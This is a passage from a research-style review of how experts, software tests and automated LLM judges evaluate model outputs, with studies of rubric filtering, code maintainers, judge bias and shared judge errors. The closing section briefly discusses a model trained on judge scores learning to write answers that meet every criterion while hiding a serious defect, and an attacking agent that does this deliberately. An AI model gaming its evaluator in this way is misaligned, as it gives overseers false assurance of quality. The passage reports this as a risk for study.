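*RubricBench*, *PRBench* and *Xpertbench* all restrict what experts contribute. RubricBench's senior reviewer kept only criteria that reflected a consensus and removed those that seemed subjective or ambiguous. PRBench's experts had to write criteria that were either true or false of an answer and that most readers would agree on. Xpertbench's reviewers dropped whole tasks if success depended on subjective preference. Tkachenko and colleagues go further and advise against "subjective/complex criteria that a simple verifier model cannot reliably grade", which means the verifier's limits determine what a rubric can include.

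Such filters are useful because a criterion that experts dispute makes the score depend on who does the grading, and a model trained on it would learn one person's taste. But filters that remove idiosyncratic views could also remove tacit judgment. For example, a litigator may sense that the tone of a settlement letter will harden the other side. A colleague might disagree, and "the tone will not harden the other side" is hard to mark true or false, so the criterion would probably be removed before the rubric reached an automated judge. The judge's scores could then match the experts' perfectly on the remaining criteria without showing that this one was lost.

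This is an inference, since none of these researchers report what their filters removed or whether it would have changed any verdicts. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Annotators' votes may contain preferences that their rubrics miss. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' votes picked out the better answer more often than their rubric scores did, although answer length explains part of the difference. Sun and colleagues found that their learned criteria led to the right choice on 152 RubricBench pairs (13.3%) where the human rubric led to the wrong one. But the human rubric alone was right on another 155 pairs, and some of these differences may be errors by the judge.

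In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user asked for a polite email with a simple message. The human rubric rewarded completeness and favoured a reply with extra topics, while the learned criteria favoured the reply that kept to the request. The annotators could have included "keeps to the requested content" in their rubric, since it involves nothing tacit and is easy to write as a yes-or-no criterion.

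Other evidence suggests that the loss is small, at least on general questions. People using RubricBench's filtered rubrics matched the preference labels 92% of the time, so the rubrics seem to omit little that affected those labels. PRBench has categories of criteria for practical usefulness and for handling uncertainty, so professionals can turn at least some of their judgment into checkable statements. Its experts' moderate agreement suggests that applying the criteria still takes judgment. Neither result is strong evidence about tasks like the settlement letter, where tone and strategy may decide the outcome.

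Researchers could measure the loss by keeping the criteria they now discard. They would ask a new group of experts to vote on pairs of answers, then test whether adding the discarded criteria to the retained ones helps predict the votes. If it does, the filter has removed something that experts share. Researchers could also publish each criterion with the percentage of experts who endorsed it, so developers can see which standards are contested and decide whether to use them.

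Using models to draft rubrics may add another loss. For Xpertbench, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a first draft from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then reworked the draft. This saves time, but noticing a missing criterion is harder than deleting a bad one. An expert who writes a few criteria before seeing the draft would at least have something to compare it with.

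## Maintainers' code review compared with tests and automated judges

Software can be checked with tests, which medicine and law mostly lack. A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the one the test's writer expected. Once written, a test can be run without an expert or an automated judge. But passing the tests is seldom enough to get a change into a real project. The maintainer, the person responsible for the project, reads each proposed change (a pull request) and either merges it into the project's code or rejects it.

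### What a maintainer weighs beyond working code

Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file, and a contributor sends a fix. A test can confirm that the crash is gone. The maintainer also asks whether the fix reports errors the way the rest of the project does, whether another part of the program relied on the old behaviour, and whether the next person to edit the file will understand it. The maintainer also considers the size of the change, because a fix that reformats forty other files may work and still take more time to review than it is worth.

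Project conventions are domain norms on a small scale. Contributor guides state some of them, such as how to word a commit message. Others exist only in the code and in years of review comments, so an excellent programmer from another project may not know them.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down their standards for its FrontierCode benchmark. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and defined what "mergeable" means in each. They spent over 40 hours per task. Their criteria cover correctness, tests, scope, style and the project's coding standards. A change that misses any blocking criterion scores zero, as *sudo L7* (2026) explains. Under an ordinary weighted sum, tidy style could partly make up for a broken feature.

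### METR's comparison of maintainers with tests

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to fix each problem, and the change counts as successful if it passes the tests. METR wanted to know how many of the successful changes a maintainer would merge.

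Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by GPT-5 and four Claude models. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where any change came from. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for more work and gave the main reason. They also estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

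The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore treated the 32% rejection rate as noise in the review process and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

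| Average over five models | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

METR reports the gaps, and the other figures are calculated from those gaps and the 68%. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The calculation counts every change that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem.

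The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 human-written changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, so the gap could be about 16 to 30 points. METR's published error margins leave out this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good changes. If they also accepted some bad ones, the real gap is larger.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap there may be due to that person's strictness.

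### Why maintainers turned down changes that passed

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. All three occurred among changes that had passed the tests. Part of the gap between the maintainers' decisions and the test results therefore comes from faults the tests missed, rather than from conventions or taste.

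The reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to do what the problem required. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on it than the Anthropic models.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

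The models are also old. The newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. Subtracting 24 points from that score would not give a newer model's acceptance rate.

In a smaller 2025 comparison, METR's staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were much harder, and the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2026 results are more trustworthy because real maintainers reviewed the code, but a 17-line fix offers few chances to damage other parts of a program or make it harder to maintain. The 2026 study may therefore understate how much maintainers add on large changes.

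### Who notices that a test is too weak

Better tests would close part of the gap METR found, but someone has to notice what the existing tests miss. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes tests that require details missing from the task description and tests that check so little that incomplete work passes.

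An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task separately. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 in the agent review. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

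This suggests that engineers are better at knowing what is missing from a set of tests. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the engineers often gave a task several labels, and some of the difference may come from how each side sorted the same faults. Both sides also looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither figure includes weak tests that the filter missed.

### Judges with the answer in front of them

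METR compared maintainers' reviews only with tests, so the gap it found doesn't show how well an automated judge would do. Unlike a test, a judge can read code for style and scope. Other researchers have compared judges with developers directly, and the results depend on what the judge has to decide.

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) ran five methods of searching for security flaws on 50 functions, each with one known flaw. The methods produced 912 findings. GPT-5.4 judged whether each finding described the known flaw, with access to the flaw's official description and the patch that fixed it. Two doctoral students in security labelled a random sample of 50 findings. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with GPT-5.4 on 48.

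By the published counts, only about 13% of the findings matched a known flaw, so a judge that always answered "no match" would have agreed with the students on about 43 of the 50. GPT-5.4's two errors were both matches that it rejected. The sample probably contained only about seven matches, so the model may miss a fair number of matches. Its acceptances were much more reliable, since Liu and Böhme checked every match it accepted in the whole study and found one mistake.

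Finding a flaw without the answer is harder. The best of the five methods, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained 39 of the 50 flaws. In three of the cases it missed, an auditor would have needed to know the specific application. One program had a rule that users who aren't allowed to download a file shouldn't be able to share it either. The rule was specific to that project, and the function didn't contain it.

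Judges did well on another narrow question, whether a later change repairs a fault in an earlier one. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.78 on changes written by AI agents, about the same as the 0.77 between two people.

An automated judge can be reliable when it accepts code but unreliable when it rejects it. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 human-labelled resolutions of merge conflicts, which arise when two people edit the same code. The judge accepted no bad resolutions but rejected about 35% of the good ones. On resolutions written by language models, however, it accepted four of the five that failed a basic check of the code's structure. An ordinary program can detect such faults with certainty, so developers should run one before consulting a judge.

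Google researchers studied whether a patch that passes the tests really fixes the bug, which is closer to the question a maintainer asks. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* reports that human reviewers working independently had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.307, and that a shared rubric improved their agreement considerably. The researchers then had one language model draft a rubric for each bug, which a person helped finalise, and a second model judge patches against it. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which gives the results for 115 patches, the judge's kappa was 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the human reviewers were unanimous and 0.57 on contested ones. These figures concern whether the fix is valid, which is only part of what a maintainer decides.

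### Judges asked about quality in general

Agreement is lower when the judge has to assess quality more broadly. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) introduces 18 judges, each of which counts one type of problem in a patch. Two researchers with more than eight years of Java experience counted the same problems in 100 patches. The correlation between their counts and the judges' ranged from 0.395 to 0.684 across problem types.

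*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automated judges compare two web applications built for the same request. Annotators with software engineering backgrounds had labelled 654 pairs as a win for one side or a tie. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with those labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people. Always choosing the most common label would match them 42% of the time. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

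Automated judges and people may disagree partly about when to call a tie. Two experts agreed on only 65% of a sample of pairs without a rubric and 92% with one. When the researchers left out ties, the figures were 91.3% and 95.5%, so the rubric seems to have helped mainly by settling when two applications were equally good. The rubric helped the automated judges little when they compared two applications side by side, unlike the human-written rubrics in *RubricBench*.

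The judges also took requirements too literally. One requirement was a row for rating a "Demonstration", and the page had a row with the same purpose called "Presentation". The instructions said to accept equivalent features. A person accepted the row, but a language model and an agent that operated the page both rejected it.

Reading code is also no substitute for running it. In a separate test with 502 cases, GPT-4.1 judged from the code alone whether a web page could do a given task. It approved 90.0% of the tasks that worked, but only 72.1% of the tasks it approved actually worked. For an agent that clicked through the page, 82.4% of the approved tasks worked, but it approved only 70.3% of the working ones, partly because it got stuck on pages that were fine.

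Automated judges suit questions they can answer by comparing the code with something in the prompt, such as a known flaw, an accepted fix or a specific criterion. They are less suited to deciding whether a project should accept a change, especially if they see only the change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that, when researchers checked a judge's labels, they found that labelling a change from scratch often required knowledge of the repository, such as whether a certain value could ever be false. Giving the judge access to the whole repository could provide some of that knowledge.

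Many projects use review bots, but merge rates are weak evidence of how good the bots are. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of AI-written changes that only bots had commented on and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They take this as evidence that bots can't replace human reviewers. But a maintainer who has no interest in a change may never comment on it, which leaves only the bot's comments. Comparing bots with people would require both to review the same changes.

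### Verdicts that depend on more than the code

Maintainers' decisions also reflect factors other than expertise. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
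|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Restructuring said to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

These differences are upper limits on the effect of the label because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about further *human* explanation. The answers also describe what people think they would do, which may differ from what they do.

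Lower trust in AI-written code can be reasonable. Tests can't prove that restructured code behaves exactly as before, so it helps to know that a person has understood the change and will maintain it. One respondent wrote, "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does." But a reviewer who trusts identical code less because of its label is judging the contributor as well as the code. METR's maintainers didn't see such labels, although they may sometimes have guessed which changes came from a model.

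Reviewers can also be too lenient with AI-written changes. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that AI agents often wrote new code where they could have reused existing code, yet reviewers commented more neutrally or positively on their changes than on human-written ones. A comment's tone is only a weak guide to the reviewer's verdict, but the finding suggests that reviewers may overlook duplication when the code looks tidy.

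Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 AI-written changes meant to restructure code. Projects merged 73.5% of them. The researchers ran Pylint, a program that checks Python code for poor style and likely mistakes, and got usable results for 239 of the merged changes. Of these, 129 added new warnings, although 73 of those also removed old ones. Another program, Bandit, found new security warnings in 27 merged changes.

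These warnings don't prove that the reviewers were careless. The most common Pylint warnings concerned long lines and missing function descriptions, which a project may not care about. Most of the new security warnings concerned risky habits, and few concerned serious holes.

A merge may not involve a second person. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged AI-written changes, compared with 57.6% of merged human-written ones. A developer who trains a reward model on merged and rejected changes would therefore often count contributors' approval of their own work as a maintainer's approval.

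### Which rejections could become written criteria

The reasons maintainers give can show how much of their knowledge a rubric could hold. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for changes that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects and sorted the maintainers' reasons into about 25 types. The table regroups those types by what a judge would need to reach the same verdict. A change can have more than one reason.

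| What the verdict depends on | Examples | Times given |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and project records | Breaks the AI policy, duplicates another change, doesn't build | 466 |
| Understanding the code | Doesn't fix the problem, prevents a fault that can't occur | 162 |
| A sense of worth and proportion | Pointless, too large, makes no sense to the maintainer | 292 |
| A general impression | Looks AI-generated | 117 |
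| The contributor or the maintainer's views | New account, no reply to questions, opposition to AI | 124 |

These changes include only code that maintainers had already labelled as slop, so they are not typical of all rejected code. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the 1,779 changes that the researchers could still read, or about a quarter, although the paper's abstract says that most had no reason. Two projects account for 339 of the 439, and in the other projects the share is about a tenth.

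**The rejections in the first row reflect norms that projects can write down.** Many projects already have, and bots enforce some of these norms. For example, bots flagged or closed 79 changes for ignoring contributor guidelines. Most of the quality problems that METR describes as departures from project standards probably reflect such norms too, although a project may first have to put its unwritten habits into words.

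*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, suggests that models can help write rubrics. AI agents wrote rubrics for documentation tasks without seeing the maintainers' rubrics, and covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria. By contrast, the small model that wrote medical rubrics in *RubricRAG* missed over half of the physicians' criteria. The agents in *DoGBench* wrote 361 criteria, of which 59.8% appeared in the maintainers' rubrics. The others may be useless, or they may be standards that the maintainers forgot to list. *DoGBench* had only one maintainer per project, so the researchers couldn't separate the project's norms from that person's priorities.

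The rejections in the second row concern faults more than norms. A maintainer can say exactly what is wrong, and a better test or a capable judge with access to the repository could often find the fault. The hard part may be realising that the request itself is based on a mistake, as with the SQL converter in *RubricBench*.

The third row is the most likely to involve tacit judgment, though even there much of the knowledge could be written down and hasn't been. In one example from Raskin and colleagues, a maintainer considered a change pointless because it edited code the project had already marked as outdated. A rule against that is easy to add to a rubric. Another maintainer wrote only "Not sure it makes sense", which gives a judge nothing to apply. A project can also limit the size of changes, but deciding that a large change is worthwhile requires a view of where the project is going.

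The reason "looks AI-generated" is harder to classify. A maintainer who has read hundreds of AI-generated changes may recognise them from many small clues, much as Polanyi's students learned to read an X-ray, but may also be wrong. Only 14% of the contributors said from the start that they used AI, and nobody checked whether the rest did. Even a correct guess that AI wrote a change doesn't show that the change is bad, so this is a poor criterion to build into an automated judge.

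Language models have trouble inferring maintainers' unstated reasons for rejecting changes. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), the main model's labels for why changes had failed matched a researcher's in 88% of cases. Yet it and a second model labelled most of the maintainers' rejections "unclear", even when the two models agreed.

Maintainers rated about 85% of METR's human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, but accepted only 68%. So they rejected roughly one in six of all these changes despite considering them nearly finished. Those rejections could reflect tacit judgment that other maintainers share, or one person's taste. METR assigned each change to a single maintainer, so its data can't separate the two.

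## How judges are validated and why losses go unseen

Researchers who compare automated judges with doctors, lawyers or maintainers can spend months recruiting experts, but a product team usually has less time and fewer experts. How the team checks its judge determines which losses it can notice.

### How one team checked its judge

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a three-person university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching. The developers first used online guides to draft criteria for an automated judge, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts who were consultants at the university's teaching centre.

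The experts edited the criteria in a shared document and compared the judge's scores with their own view of the same answers. They found mismatches but made only minor edits, because they couldn't see how changing a criterion affected the judge's score. Some also struggled to remember that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot.

Later the team asked experts to rate chatbot conversations so it could compare their ratings with the judge's. For each rating, an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied and justify a score. This was too tedious, so the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They tried different prompts until the judge's results came closer to the experts' ratings and their own.

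These shortcuts save time but can hide losses. A developer can learn from a workshop that advice should suit the size of the class, but they are less likely to spot a kind of bad advice that nobody in the workshop mentioned. A judge tuned to match the developers would look accurate while missing the same things they do. If a team tries enough prompts on one small set of answers, some prompt will match by luck, so the final check needs answers the team hasn't used for tuning.

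The team also questioned criteria on which most answers got perfect scores. The technical lead reasoned that such a criterion might not be important, since it didn't separate the models. That makes sense if the answers really meet the criterion, but a judge that can't detect a certain kind of omission will also give nearly every answer full marks. The team might then drop the criterion that most needs an expert's attention.

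This was a single academic team, so other teams may check their judges more thoroughly.

### A more careful procedure

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work. They also publish a procedure for collecting the expert labels against which a team checks a judge:

1. Recruit experts from the right sub-specialty, since experience in cardiology doesn't qualify a doctor to grade answers about cancer.
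2. Check the draft instructions for ambiguous definitions, unclear scales and missing edge cases.
3. Give all the experts the same trial batch, chosen to be varied and full of edge cases. They label it independently, discuss their differences and update the instructions.
4. Label the full set and measure expert-expert agreement.
5. Send only the disputed items back for discussion. If two experts can't agree, a neutral expert decides.
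6. Treat the reconciled labels as correct, and use the pattern of disagreements to revise both the instructions and the judge's criteria.

When experts label independently first, one who notices something unusual records it before a more confident colleague can argue against it. The discussion then gives the others a chance to see it too. Chen and colleagues recommend this procedure from experience but don't test it against a simpler one.

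Chen and colleagues also didn't check all their judges equally well. They compared one legal judge with four experts who each had at least ten years of practice or academic experience. But they never calibrated the judge behind their safety results, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, against people. GLM-5.2 graded 11,167 test cases for each of five models, once with reasoning and once without. It had also written many of the prompts and was one of the five models. They disclose all this, but a pass rate such as 93.35% looks precise even though nobody has measured how often the grader is wrong.

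### Why a small sample misses serious faults

Teams usually check a judge on a small random sample. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a dangerous fault. A sample of 100 answers will contain two faulty ones on average, and 13% of the time it will contain none. Even if the sample contains two, a judge that catches only half of such faults has a one-in-four chance of catching both and appearing perfect.

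Experts would have to label 1,500 answers to see about 30 dangerous ones, which would cost about $62,500 at $500 an hour and five minutes per label. A judge can also agree with an expert on 86% of answers while passing most of the bad ones, so the overall agreement rate won't reveal the problem.

Unell and colleagues developed a method for choosing which items experts label. Compared with random sampling, it reduced the average error in estimates of a judge's reliability by 18.7%, and in 65% of comparisons it was better at deciding whether a judge met a preset standard. But the method estimates how closely the judge's scores follow human scores across all items, so a team would learn little about rare faults even from a more precise estimate. Adding answers with planted faults, like the clinical notes with deleted facts, would give the team enough bad cases to measure how many the judge misses.

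### Agreement among judges

When experts are scarce, a team may compare several judges with one another instead. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 23 models answer 74 questions from Brazilian exams for judicial posts, and four automated judges scored the answers against the official rubrics.

The researchers measured how similarly the judges ranked the models with Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

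W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of judges and n the number of models. To find S, they add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total, square the differences and sum them. W is 1 if all the judges give the same ranking and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Here it was 0.984. Any two judges put about 96% of the pairs of models in the same order, on average.

No human graders took part, so this figure can't show whether the judges marked as a Brazilian examiner would. Four judges that all overlooked invented citations could still produce nearly identical rankings. The figure also reveals little about agreement on individual answers, because each model's rank comes from its average over 74 questions, which evens out many disagreements. Those averages ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, so judges could differ on many answers and still rank the models similarly.

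To test whether the judges recognise excellent work, Pires and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and asked it to answer the questions. The judges scored its answers at 9.96 on average. This shows that the judges reward answers that satisfy the rubric, but not that they would notice a serious error the rubric doesn't mention. The researchers caution that agreement isn't correctness and recommend having people check a sample. In the study of human rights cases, the automated judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness much more than they agreed with law students.

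### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also prefer answers from the model it runs on. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. The same models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

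average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge.

A positive result means that the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model gains no advantage simply by writing good answers. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

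Having a rubric made almost no difference to the preference, which was 1.26 places on 100 questions without one. Hiding the models' names didn't remove the preference either, and revealing them reduced it by 0.09 places.

A team that checks only scores could easily miss this bias. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

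Judges' preference for their own answers probably extends to their model family. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure includes each judge's preference for its own answers. But that preference alone would produce a family figure of only about 0.6, because half of the family's ranked answers come from the sibling model. The published averages imply that a judge also moves its sibling's answers up by roughly 1.2 places.

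Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows which judge's rankings were closer to an expert's. A judge may sometimes be right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges do. Still, changing the judge could change the winner for a developer choosing between an OpenAI model and a Google model. Checking the judge on answers from only one of those models wouldn't reveal this.

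### Different judges with the same errors

Using judges from several companies dilutes each judge's preference for its own answers, but it helps less with errors that the judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different kind of judge makes different errors. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs that people had already labelled.

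On all seven datasets that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among Jev and the three language-model judges, but 0.31 between them and the human labels. (This version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.)

The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets, 84 in all. On these items, the three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

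Many of these may not be clear errors. Seventy-two of Jev's 84 came from datasets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those 72. Most of the datasets also cover ordinary writing and conversation rather than professional work. One exception is HealthBench, which physicians labeled. The language-model judges repeated 44.4% of Decider's confident errors there, a smaller overlap but still well above the 24.8% expected by chance.

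Shared errors limit what a second judge can add. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language-model judge. With the companies' cheaper models, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers picked the best confidence cut-off in hindsight. Pooling the judges' verdicts brought no reliable gain over the most accurate judge. A second judge's agreement therefore adds less assurance than a team might expect, even if the judge comes from another company.

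### Where models disagree, people often do too

Disagreement among models is more informative. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, the three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts using the same codebook (written definitions and rules for applying labels).

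The researchers set one person's labels aside and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the seven studies with better human agreement, models matched the set-aside labels on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed and 66% when they didn't. The 66% is not necessarily a poor result, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third must match exactly one of them, so the average human match is 50%.

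The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the people. With p as the share of models answering yes, the researchers measured this as

2p(1 − p),

which is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the same seven studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they weren't.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model disagrees with a person, researchers shouldn't assume the model is wrong, because the text or the codebook may be ambiguous. When they clarified one codebook, agreement among the three human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha), and most of the recent models also agreed with them more closely. This is good evidence that some apparent losses come from unclear instructions. It is weaker evidence about expert knowledge that no codebook contains, such as the knowledge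 a doctor uses to grade an answer, because the three annotators weren't specialists in all 14 topics and deliberately used only what the codebook said.

The finding suggests that a team could save money on experts by running several models over thousands of answers and sending a person only those on which the models disagree. This method can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model passes a legal memo that leaves out the filing deadline, no lawyer sees the memo. A value of 0.250 is also roughly what would result if two of 13 models disagreed with the rest, so even on texts that people disagreed about, the models often leaned clearly one way.

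Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people also code a random sample, which may reveal shared errors if they are common enough to appear in it. But their basic method for handling the remaining ambiguity assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct, though they relax this assumption in an appendix.

### Letting experts explain the contested cases

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among models to decide where experts should improve a codebook. Two education experts had spent six months developing definitions for 29 things a tutor might do, such as giving a hint. The researchers had six models from different companies label 6,595 lines from tutoring sessions using the earliest version of the codebook. They then tried three ways of getting the experts' help with the labels and lines on which the models disagreed. In each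 case, a language model drafted the changes to the codebook.

The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models use it to label 4,032 other lines, then comparing the models' combined labels with labels the experts had agreed on.

| Codebook | Time per expert on the revision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | none | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 53 minutes | 52.0% or 53.7% |
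| Experts answered the model's questions | 179 minutes | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled contested lines and gave reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | not comparable | 57.8% |

The two figures for editing and the range for answering questions come from different ways of using the experts' input. The best result came from having each expert label 60 contested lines without seeing the models' labels and write a reason for each. The improvement was greatest on the labels the models had disagreed on most, where weighted F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

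Editing a model's draft hardly helped, which adds to the doubts about benchmarks whose experts revise model-drafted rubrics. An expert judging a particular case may notice a distinction that doesn't come to mind when reading a general rule.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the method mattered, because the researchers didn't test labels without reasons or have experts label random lines for comparison. The experts had also finished their six months of work before the experiment, and they labelled the contested lines last, after editing drafts and answering questions. They may have needed that experience to write such useful reasons. Labelling also led to changes in 24 codebook entries, while most of the question-answering versions changed only 12.

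The results also show that many errors can go unnoticed when a team looks only for disagreement among models. On the third of the labels where the models agreed most, weighted F1 was only 0.660 with the earliest codebook and 0.727 with the best one. The models often agreed on a label that the experts had rejected, and such a team would have sent few of those lines to the experts.

### What happens to models trained on a judge's scores

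All these errors matter more when a judge's scores become the reward in training. A model could then learn by accident to write the kind of answer that Rubric Armor's attacking agent writes on purpose, one that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the team evaluated the new model with a judge from another company, that judge could share the first judge's errors and miss the defect too.

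None of these studies, however, had experts compare a model trained on a judge's scores or a generated rubric with the same model trained on expert labels, and none found that experts rated a model worse after such training. The closest sign of harm is that the small model trained on LEGIT scores covered fewer legal issues after training, but an automated judge measured that drop, not lawyers. Training on written criteria can also produce results that experts prefer, as it did in the psychotherapy study.

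Thomson's large set of expert ratings can't isolate the effect of training either. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and relied on automated judges during development. Experts then compared the finished system with rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic in more than 3,000 conversations, without knowing which system was which. On legal questions, they rated Thomson 5 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale for completeness, but between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher for legal soundness.

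Thomson's access to licensed legal databases could alone explain its more complete answers, since its rivals could search only the web. When Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had only news tools, experts preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the reduced one on 24%.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same questions, using experts' scores as the reward for one and an automated judge's scores for the other. Experts who didn't know which copy wrote each answer would then grade the answers and note anything missing.
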